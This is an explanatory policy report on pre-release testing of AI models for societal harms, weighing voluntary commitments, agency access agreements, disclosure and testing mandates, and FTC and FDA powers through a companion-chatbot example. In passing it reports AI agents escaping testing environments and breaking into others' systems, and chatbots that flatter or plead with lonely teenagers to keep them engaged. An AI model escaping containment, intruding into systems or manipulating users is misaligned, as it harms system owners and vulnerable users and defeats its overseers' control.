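# Voluntary and Mandatory Pre-Release Testing of AI Models for Societal Harms

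## What is tested before release, and the ways testing can be secured

Pre-release testing is the structured examination of an AI model before the public can use it. The company that built the model does much of this testing and usually reports some of the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and known risks. Academics, auditors and government institutes also do some testing.

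Testers look for catastrophic risks and societal harms. A model poses a catastrophic risk if it could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, or if it could escape human control. Societal harm is damage a model does to people or institutions through ordinary use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, dependence or manipulation. For example, a model that gives worse medical advice in Bengali than in English can harm Bengali speakers without anyone attacking or misusing it.

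Lists of societal harms and the tests for them vary. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, observed that there was no official standard for which impacts to evaluate or how. They held two workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, then spent a year reviewing literature, and identified seven categories that testers can examine in a model before it has a particular application. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, later adapted the list to grade what developers report.

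| Category | What it covers | One possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Demeaning or skewed portrayals of groups | Have the model write about people from different groups and compare the sentiment of the texts |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, threats, and material that offends in one culture and not in another | Run a toxicity classifier over a large sample of outputs |
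| Disparate performance | Worse results for some groups of users | Put the same questions in several languages or dialects and compare accuracy |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | Log power use during training with a tool such as CodeCarbon and convert it to emissions |
| Privacy and data protection | Leakage of personal information | Prompt the model for phone numbers and addresses that occur in its training data |
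| Financial costs | The expense of training and running the model, which limits who can build or use one | Add up the hours of computing at standard prices |
| Data and moderation labour | The pay and conditions of people who label data and screen content | Compare contractors' practices with the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles |

Outsiders with access to a model can test for bias, sensitive content, disparate performance and privacy problems because these show up in its behaviour, though proving that a model has memorised someone's address may also require examining the training data. Energy, money and labour are mostly facts about how the company made the model, so prompting cannot reveal them. A scheme that only lets outsiders query a model can therefore cover at most four of the seven categories.

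The tests are also cruder than a table makes them look. Solaiman and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers flag harmless sentences that name a minority and miss coded insults. Stereotype detectors can flag plain facts, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in some population. A good score is therefore some evidence about the model, but it also depends a fair amount on the test itself.

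### From the model to its effects

All seven categories belong to base-level evaluation, which tests properties a model has before anyone puts it to a particular use. Society-level evaluation studies effects that appear only in use. Solaiman and colleagues sort these effects into trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider ecosystem and environment. They suggest methods from social research, such as repeated surveys of consumers in several countries to track trust in AI output. The two levels are connected. For example, a tester can measure stereotypes in a model's output at the base level, and society-level research can then link those stereotypes to discrimination across a society.

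*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, adds a layer of evaluation between a model's capabilities and its systemic impact, which is its interaction with people. In the paper's misinformation example, a capability test measures how often the model gets facts wrong. Whether people believe the errors depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the application labels synthetic content, so testing this requires human subjects. Whether public trust in the media suffers depends on factors such as the health of fact-checking institutions, which cannot be reproduced in a laboratory.

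This limits what can be tested before release. A developer can run base-level tests on an unreleased model and try it with a small group of volunteers, but cannot observe its effects on a society that has used it for two years. Base-level tests exist for discrimination and privacy loss, though they are imperfect, but they are mostly lacking for dependence and manipulation. Solaiman and colleagues, for example, treat chatbots that win trust, stir strong emotions or encourage self-harm as a matter of overreliance, which falls on the society side of their framework.

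Suppose a company wants to sell teenagers a companion chatbot, an app that offers an artificial friend. The company probably did not train the underlying model. It licenses one from a large developer and adds a personality, a memory of past conversations, content filters and an age check. Testing the model is only part of testing the resulting product, which researchers often call a "system". The developer can test the model for slurs and leaked addresses, but not for whether a lonely fifteen-year-old will drop her friends for a persona that another company has not yet written. The app's maker knows the persona but may lack the staff and training data to repeat the developer's tests. A rule that binds only the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, would not cover the chatbot's maker.

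### Who does the testing

In first-party evaluation, a developer tests its own model, while in third-party evaluation, someone independent of the developer tests it. The developer knows how it built the model and can fix faults before launch, but it has an incentive to overlook faults that could delay the launch or harm its reputation. An independent evaluator has less incentive to overlook them but depends on the access the developer grants.

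Developers' reports and outside evaluations also differ in timing. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources published afterwards, most of them written entirely by third parties. The third parties gave far more detail on social impacts, but only after the public had the models. Some outside bodies get access to models earlier or work with developers' cooperation. Reuel and colleagues reviewed such reports from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them from the comparison because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

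Independence is also a matter of degree. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a stake in this year's findings. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a legal and technical review of US proposals to regulate AI, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues write that the independence of outside auditors and the accuracy of their audits are both notoriously hard to rely on.

### Degrees of obligation

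Weidinger and colleagues describe a process in which an evaluator picks a harm, chooses an observable measure of it, takes the measurement, and judges the result against a baseline. For the companion chatbot, "dependence" might be measured as the share of conversations in which the bot pleads with a user who is trying to say goodnight. Somebody then has to decide what share is too high. How many of these decisions the maker gets to make depends on the degree of obligation, and most proposals fall into one of five degrees.

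| Degree | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Who sees the result | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to test | The company | The company or a contractor | The company, and anyone it tells | The company |
| Agreement giving an agency access | The agency, within the agreed scope | The agency | The agency and the company | The company |
| Duty to publish results | The company | The company or a contractor | The public | The company |
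| Duty to test | The legislature or a regulator | The company or an outside auditor | The regulator, and others if the law provides | The company |
| Duty to pass before sale | The regulator | Usually the company, under the regulator's rules | The regulator | The regulator |

Real laws mix these forms. As the last column shows, under four of the five degrees a company can launch a model despite an alarming test result, though penalties or lawsuits may follow.

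A promise, or voluntary commitment, can cover any harm the company chooses, including societal harm. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that President Trump brought technology executives together in late September 2026 to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google were among the executives who met the president, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). Under a promise, the chatbot's maker would announce that it checks for dependence and self-harm content before launch. It would design the checks itself and could drop them the following year.

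The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 it added or renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the model's underlying capabilities. A bad result leads to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

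All of this concerns national security, as does the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that the order lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agree. The tests include classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The White House finalised the resulting framework in August, and Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) described it as a test of hacking capabilities. More than a month later, the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Nothing public suggests that any of this testing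 covers societal harm.

An agency's independence can also change. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

If an access agreement did cover societal harm, the chatbot's maker would give the agency access to the app before launch. Agency staff might pose as troubled teenagers and record the replies. The maker would get the findings and decide what to do about them.

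A disclosure law makes a developer publish its safety plans and test results but sets no standard the model must pass. The pressure on the developer comes from readers such as parents, journalists, investors and rival companies. The law covers societal harms only if its text names them. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a similar measure, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report certain test results to the government but not to get its approval. That duty applied to "dual-use" models, those that might pose serious security risks, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under a disclosure law that did name societal harms, the chatbot's maker would have to post its results on dependence where parents could find them, but if it had run only one weak test, that is all it would have to post.

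Under a legal duty to test, the company no longer chooses what to test. The law names the harms or the methods, and a regulator can punish a maker that skips them. The chatbot's maker might have to run a prescribed set of simulated conversations in which a teenager mentions suicide, and keep the records for inspection. It could still sell the app if the results were poor, though the records would look bad in court. Some laws also set a standard, but let the maker judge whether the product meets it and leave the regulator to check afterwards. Under this arrangement, called self-certification, the chatbot's maker would sign a declaration that the app meets the standard for minors.

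"An FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, usually means that a developer must pass tests before selling a product. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. The regulator requires tests and uses the data from them to decide whether the product may go on sale. They distinguish this from other hurdles, such as the conformity assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk uses. Approval can cover societal harm if the required tests do. The chatbot's maker would have to submit its evidence, possibly including a trial with teenage volunteers, and wait for a decision. The regulator could refuse approval or ask for another trial. The June 2026 order, by contrast, authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported.

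Which degree is best depends largely on questions of fact, on which the positions differ. The first is whether companies test for societal harm unprompted. If they did so thoroughly, promises might be enough, but the release reports that Reuel and colleagues graded were thin. The second is whether mandates produce real tests or paperwork. Guha and colleagues warn that rules which ignore what regulators and engineers can actually do may end up as "window dressing". The third is whether anyone can measure these harms before millions of people have the product. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, where the first difficulty is to say what a concept means. A regulator cannot sensibly demand a pass mark for dependence until someone has done that. The last question is how much of a burden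 gatekeeping imposes. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the expense to the experiments that come before the regulator's decision. For the chatbot, that could mean months of trials, during which teenagers would go without the app or talk to an untested one.

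## The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments want to avoid such delays. Most agree that someone should test models before release, but they expect companies to do it sooner and more skillfully under a voluntary commitment than under a law. The Biden and Trump administrations have both relied on these commitments. When the White House presented its latest agreement with AI companies in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

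The simplest argument for voluntary commitments is speed. In May 2023 the Biden White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by 21 July it had commitments from seven companies, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Congress has been slower. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's AI task force, less than two years after it reported, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A companion chatbot can gain a great many teenage users in a year, so if a law takes three years to write, much of the harm will already have happened.

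The companies also have much of the expertise. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues for independent testing, but its figures support Trump's point. Private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An agency would have to hire from the same small pool at government salaries.

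The argument that developers have the most relevant expertise is stronger for hacking than for societal harm. Clinical psychologists know more than machine-learning engineers about what dependence looks like in a fifteen-year-old, and most of them don't work for AI developers. But a chatbot's developer holds the conversation logs, and outside psychologists cannot study them without its cooperation.

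Supporters also want tests that can change as models do. A legislator who wrote a bias test in 2023 would probably have had typed questions and answers in mind, but an AI companion that speaks aloud and remembers past conversations needs a different test. Two parties to an agreement can change the test quickly. NIST said it drafted its 2026 testing agreements with developers to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

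Finally, companies may share more with an agency that cannot punish them. Developers often give CAISI models without their safeguards, but a company's lawyers would probably object if the agency could fine the company for what it found. Similarly, American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons, because they would be slower to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their certificates. But this system operates alongside a regulator with full powers, so it is a better argument for adding a voluntary channel to regulation than for relying on voluntary reporting alone.

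The worry about punishment has some basis in an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FTC is examining OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, as well as METR, which tests both companies' unreleased models. A company that expects a regulator to demand an evaluator's files may show the evaluator less next time.

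Companies have sometimes held models back without being legally required to. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in spring 2026 because of the cybersecurity risks. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Hatheway grants that Anthropic's decision looked responsible, but objects that the public then depends on the discretion of a few executives. Neither decision is known to have involved discrimination, privacy or dependence.

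### What companies have promised since 2023

Supporters can point to seven agreements and policies in a little over three years, which the table lists in order. None has a published penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

| Date | Instrument | Companies | Subject of the testing | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Misuse, societal risks and national security | Included in testing, reporting and research |
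| September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | The same | The same |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu | "Severe and novel threats" | Included in research only |
| August 2024 | Access agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI | Capabilities and safety risks | Absent from the first published tests |
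| May 2026 | Access agreements with CAISI, the institute's successor | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Capabilities that bear on national security | None announced |
| June to August 2026 | Executive order and testing framework | Any frontier developer that agrees | Hacking capabilities | None announced |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Capabilities and alignment, with cyber, biological and chemical threats as examples | Not mentioned |

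The commitments of July 2023 had the widest scope. The companies promised "internal and external security testing" before release, partly by independent experts, to guard against biological and cyber risks and "broader societal effects". *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, gives the fuller wording. The companies would have testers attack their models to find faults, a practice called red-teaming, in areas that included "societal risks". They also promised to report publicly on their models' effects on fairness and bias, and to prioritize research on discrimination and privacy.

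These are broad promises, but a company could keep them with very little work. WilmerHale noted that the companies had not agreed on a common set of tests, and that the commitments did not specify how often or in how much detail the companies would report. A developer that spent an afternoon prompting its model for stereotypes could say that it had tested for societal risk. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the full text of the commitments, also limited the promises about particular models to those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Those promises did not cover a companion chatbot built on an older model, even if many teenagers used it.

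The eight companies that joined in September 2023 accepted the same wording. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" while it prepared an executive order and sought legislation. Biden's officials were therefore making a narrower case for voluntary commitments, as an interim measure until there was law, than Trump's officials later made, since Trump has treated them as a substitute for law.

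Societal harm first became a lower priority in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments had arranged the commitments. The companies promised red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" but only research on societal risks. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. No other text in the table includes a promise to hold a model back. But the companies set their own thresholds and were required to do so only for severe risks, so a model that made ten million people slightly lonelier would probably not reach any of them.

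The testing agreements followed a similar pattern. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later reorganised as CAISI, examine major new models before and after release. The agreements' term "safety risks" could have covered many kinds of harm. The institute and its British counterpart then published reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both dealt with biology, hacking and software development. The report on Claude also covered the strength of its safeguards, but neither report included a test for bias or dependence.

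CAISI expanded its agreements in May 2026 and renegotiated earlier ones to match directives from the commerce secretary and *America's AI Action Plan*, a White House policy of July 2025. The plan directed NIST, CAISI's parent body, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk. Officials from other parts of government can join CAISI's evaluations through a task force of national security specialists, and some testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI's more than 40 evaluations support the claim that companies will let an agency that cannot punish them test their models, but they are not evidence that companies would allow tests for societal harms.

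The renegotiation also shows that flexibility can work against the public. Officials and companies can update an agreement when models change, but they can weaken it just as easily when an administration loses interest in a subject. A statute is harder to change in either way.

The hacking tests under the June 2026 order covered an even narrower subject. According to Stanciuc, officials finished the framework for them by its two-month deadline, which is quick for a government and again supports the argument from speed. But a developer could take part in every test and learn nothing about how its model treats a depressed user.

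The *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, a one-page text signed by Trump and leaders from six companies, came out of a White House meeting on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted its main provisions. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to monitor their capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend) "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It must also make sure that its models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, as does an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026)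 reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The words "around areas like" allow for some areas beyond those listed. A model that flatters a lonely teenager to keep her talking is arguably misaligned, and a company could decide to monitor for that. But the external auditor's job is to check whether the company's controls work. If a company has no control for user dependence, the auditor has nothing to examine and can accurately report no problems.

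Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, as Stan reported. Both were among the fifteen companies that made the White House promises in 2023, only five of which signed the 2026 text. Rugaber and colleagues also observed that the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to take them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as a beginning and said it would not be the only thing the companies did.

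Societal harms had already dropped out of the commitments in the Seoul text, which dates from Biden's presidency, so Trump's return to office does not fully explain their absence. The summits focused on dangers that all the governments recognised, and it is easier to agree about nerve gas than about fair treatment. By September 2026 the companies were also answering for real break-ins by their own models. Still, no later text cancels the 2023 promises, which were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Critics can therefore still hold Google or OpenAI to its promise on bias testing and use evidence to judge whether the company has kept it.

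The promises also don't cover many of the companies whose products are most likely to cause dependence. Inflection, which signed in 2023, offered a chatbot called Pi as a supportive companion, but neither Character.AI nor Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, is listed as a signatory of any of these texts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers went further than the Joint Commitment required. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

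OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is probably the best evidence for the voluntary approach. No US law required either company to let outsiders in, and an evaluator who works alongside the staff can see things that an agency with a copy of the model would miss. The comparison with banks is generous, though, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only write a report and depends on Anthropic for its access. METR also accepts computing credits from the laboratories it works with, according to Hatheway.

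The main difficulty in testing for societal harm is the agreed scope. METR mostly measures what models can do on their own, Apollo looks for signs that they deceive their users or developers, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. Transluce builds tools that search for unexpected behaviour, which could reveal manipulation or bias if OpenAI's terms allowed that testing. None of the four specialises in discrimination or adolescent mental health. Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes, with their own money and computers, that would also test for risks to privacy and to the integrity of information. A developer could already invite such an institute to test its models on the terms that METR has.

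### Why a promise can bind

A voluntary commitment that sets no penalty can still have legal consequences, because US consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers. Suppose the maker of the companion chatbot advertises that it tests every version for self-harm content, then skips the tests to meet a launch date. The advertisement is then false, and the FTC or a state attorney general can sue, even though no statute required the tests.

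Regulators have begun to look at what AI companies tell the public. News that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic came one day after the accord was signed (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials and records of security incidents (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The states' lawsuit concerns societal harm more directly than the FTC's investigation, which was prompted by AI agents breaking into other people's systems.

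Deception law applies only to a company that has said something definite. A company that never mentions dependence cannot have lied about it. A court would struggle to call "We test for broader societal effects" false, while "we run 500 simulated conversations with distressed teenagers before every launch" is easy to check, so a cautious lawyer will recommend the vaguer pledge. It is even less certain that the law covers pledges made to a president, since a plaintiff may have to show that customers heard about them and cared.

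Investors apply another kind of pressure. Trump argued that the companies will police each other because they are at stake if something goes wrong, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots in the prospectus for its share offering, Duball reported. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so a listed developer has a reason to make sure that what it publishes about testing is true. But investors respond to harm they can see, such as a hacked website, which may make the news within days. They are less likely to respond to a slow rise in loneliness among users, which may never be traceable to one product.

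Buyers can make a developer's testing pledge enforceable by writing it into a contract. A school district that licenses a tutoring model, for example, can refuse to pay if the developer breaks the pledge. The federal government is a large enough customer to do this on a bigger scale, and in 2023 the Biden White House was preparing guidance meant to put people's rights and safety at the centre of federal AI purchases. This works less well for a companion app, because its customers are individual teenagers who simply accept its terms. However, the app's maker is a customer of the model's developer and could insist on seeing test results before licensing the model.

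Companies may also keep their voluntary commitments because they fear regulation. In 2023 that threat was fairly credible. According to WilmerHale, Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said the administration would ask Congress for "regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable". In 2026 the signatories accepted that it might make sense to write their commitments into law over time, but Trump said on the day of the signing that he would never stifle AI's growth. State legislatures were a greater threat, and they were writing laws on chatbots and automated decisions, which largely concern societal harm.

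The Trump administration has sometimes gone beyond moral pressure. In October, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, the president's new Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them, according to Curi. The force has no statutory authority, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused. Its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, who is investigating two of the companies the force is supposed to coordinate with.

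### The risk of acting together

A company that tests alone may fall behind a rival that does not test, so many supporters of voluntary commitments want companies to act together. US antitrust law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Eleven days after the lawsuit, leaders of all four companies signed the Joint Commitment and agreed to meet regularly.

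Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Trump's signature may not help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of oil companies' scheme did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had not given those officials the power to exempt them.

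The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If they share a method for measuring dependence, each remains free to launch whatever it likes, and customers may get better products. Agreeing to keep every model off the market until it passes would limit what customers can buy, which is much closer to what the subscribers allege. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until guidance comes, companies can work together on tests fairly safely, but each will probably have to decide alone whether to hold back a model that fails.

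## The case for using agencies that already exist

Some people who distrust company promises also see no need for a new AI regulator. They argue that AI does harm in particular uses, such as when a hiring tool rejects qualified women or a therapy app misses signs that a patient is suicidal. Most of these fields already have a regulatory agency that understands the harms and has legal powers to act, so Congress does not have to pass a new law.

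*The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for using existing agencies because of their expertise. Technical knowledge of AI is much the same in every field, but judging whether a use is acceptable requires knowledge of that use, and the risks in policing have little in common with those in gaming. Dozens of agencies already have that knowledge, while an agency with power over every use of AI would end up regulating the whole economy. The essay also warns that large developers could capture a new regulator and use its rules to burden smaller rivals. This argument is weaker, because the essay says the risk of capture is highest in agencies that write rules for one industry, and several of the agencies it would rely on do that.

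Supporters disagree about how much testing the agencies should demand. R Street opposes mandatory audits because developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before they were complete. Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner under President Biden, thought existing law already requires companies to look for foreseeable harm. Whether the law can require them to do so before release depends on the agency.

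### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones, even if the company promised nothing. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Discrimination, loss of privacy and manipulation can meet that test. But the FTC does not approve products before release, so it usually learns of an injury after people have suffered it.

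The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, shows how far the agency can go. From 2012 to 2020 the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before installing it, or even asked its suppliers whether they had. The system produced thousands of false matches, and these were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones. Employees acted on the matches by following customers, searching them or calling the police. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2023) describes an 11-year-old girl whom an employee stopped and searched because of a false match.

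Rite Aid settled in December 2023 without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned it from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. The order also required Rite Aid to test any other system that used customers' biometric data for security, and any facial recognition system it used after the ban ended. Rite Aid would have to run these tests before deployment and at least once a year afterwards, under conditions that closely matched real use. The tests had to measure the error rate and any statistically significant differences by race, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination. Rite Aid could not deploy a system without sound scientific evidence that it was likely to be accurate. The company also had to shut a system down if it found a risk of discrimination or severe emotional distress that it could not promptly remove.

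The order imposed a binding duty to test for societal harm before release, and the FTC obtained it without a new statute. But it came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, years before the ban on facial recognition was due to end, so it never had to run the tests on a new facial-recognition system. Bedoya called the order a baseline for other companies, but it bound only Rite Aid, so others could treat it as just a warning.

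The FTC can also demand information from companies that it does not suspect of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, on seven companies with consumer chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after deployment, how they make money from users' engagement, and how they develop and approve characters. These questions bear directly on dependence and manipulation. A company that has never tested for either must disclose that, but the FTC cannot use a 6(b) study to require testing.

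The study's results will also arrive late. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that such studies usually take about five years and that he expected to publish this one in 2027. He said he wanted to understand the market before suing anyone in it. Under Ferguson the FTC has mostly pursued false claims about AI products, and it has undone some of its earlier work. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people had used to produce fake reviews, because it thought the case unduly burdened innovation.

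The FTC has moved faster in investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over escaped AI agents. It opened that investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Curi reported that by mid-October the agency was planning to make executives testify. It has also subpoenaed privacy policies, so the investigation could turn up societal harms.

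An agency's leaders can also use a broad power for whatever purpose they choose. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a developer probably commits false advertising if it steers a model's answers towards goals that users do not expect. The developer could avoid liability by clearly disclosing those goals. Still, a company that adjusts its model to reduce stereotypes might wonder whether it was taking a legal risk, and people who want more bias testing hope for roughly the opposite effect from the FTC. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), a critical opinion piece, objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and that the Supreme Court treats such choices as editing, which the First Amendment protects.

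Congress can also limit the agency's powers. In 1978 the FTC proposed to restrict television advertising of sugary foods to children. The *Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, including a psychiatric condition. In slides for a meeting of outside advisers, the FDA (2025) gave examples of how it treats different apps. It does not consider an app that sends daily motivational tips to be a device. It does not intend to regulate an app that teaches coping skills to patients with diagnosed anxiety. But it fully regulates an app that delivers behavioural therapy for a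 psychiatric disorder alongside a clinician's treatment.

The advisers met in November 2025 to discuss a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would treat adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted trials with participants who resembled real patients and statistics that accounted for missed warning signs and adverse events. For a version that diagnosed and treated people without a clinician, they wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. For children and adolescents, they wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists. The risks they named included self-harm and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

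The FDA can therefore demand evidence about dependence before a product goes on sale, which no voluntary commitment has required. But it has had little practice with generative AI. At the time of the meeting, it had not cleared any mental health tool that used generative AI, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). In August 2026, the agency was still asking the public how it should regulate such devices.

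A company can avoid the FDA's rules for medical devices by describing its product carefully. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is not a medical device. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), from a research institute that studies technology's social effects, says that many developers deliberately present their chatbots as wellness or companionship products to avoid these rules. The FDA can consider advertising and other evidence of a company's intentions as well as the label, but it must find some intention to treat illness before it can regulate a product as a device.

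Users pay little attention to the distinction between chatbots designed for therapy and general ones. Scholars writing for Stanford HAI (2025), a university research institute, cite a survey in which 24 percent of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health purposes. Many people turn to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The FDA's advisers gave little help with these general chatbots, since their chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools.

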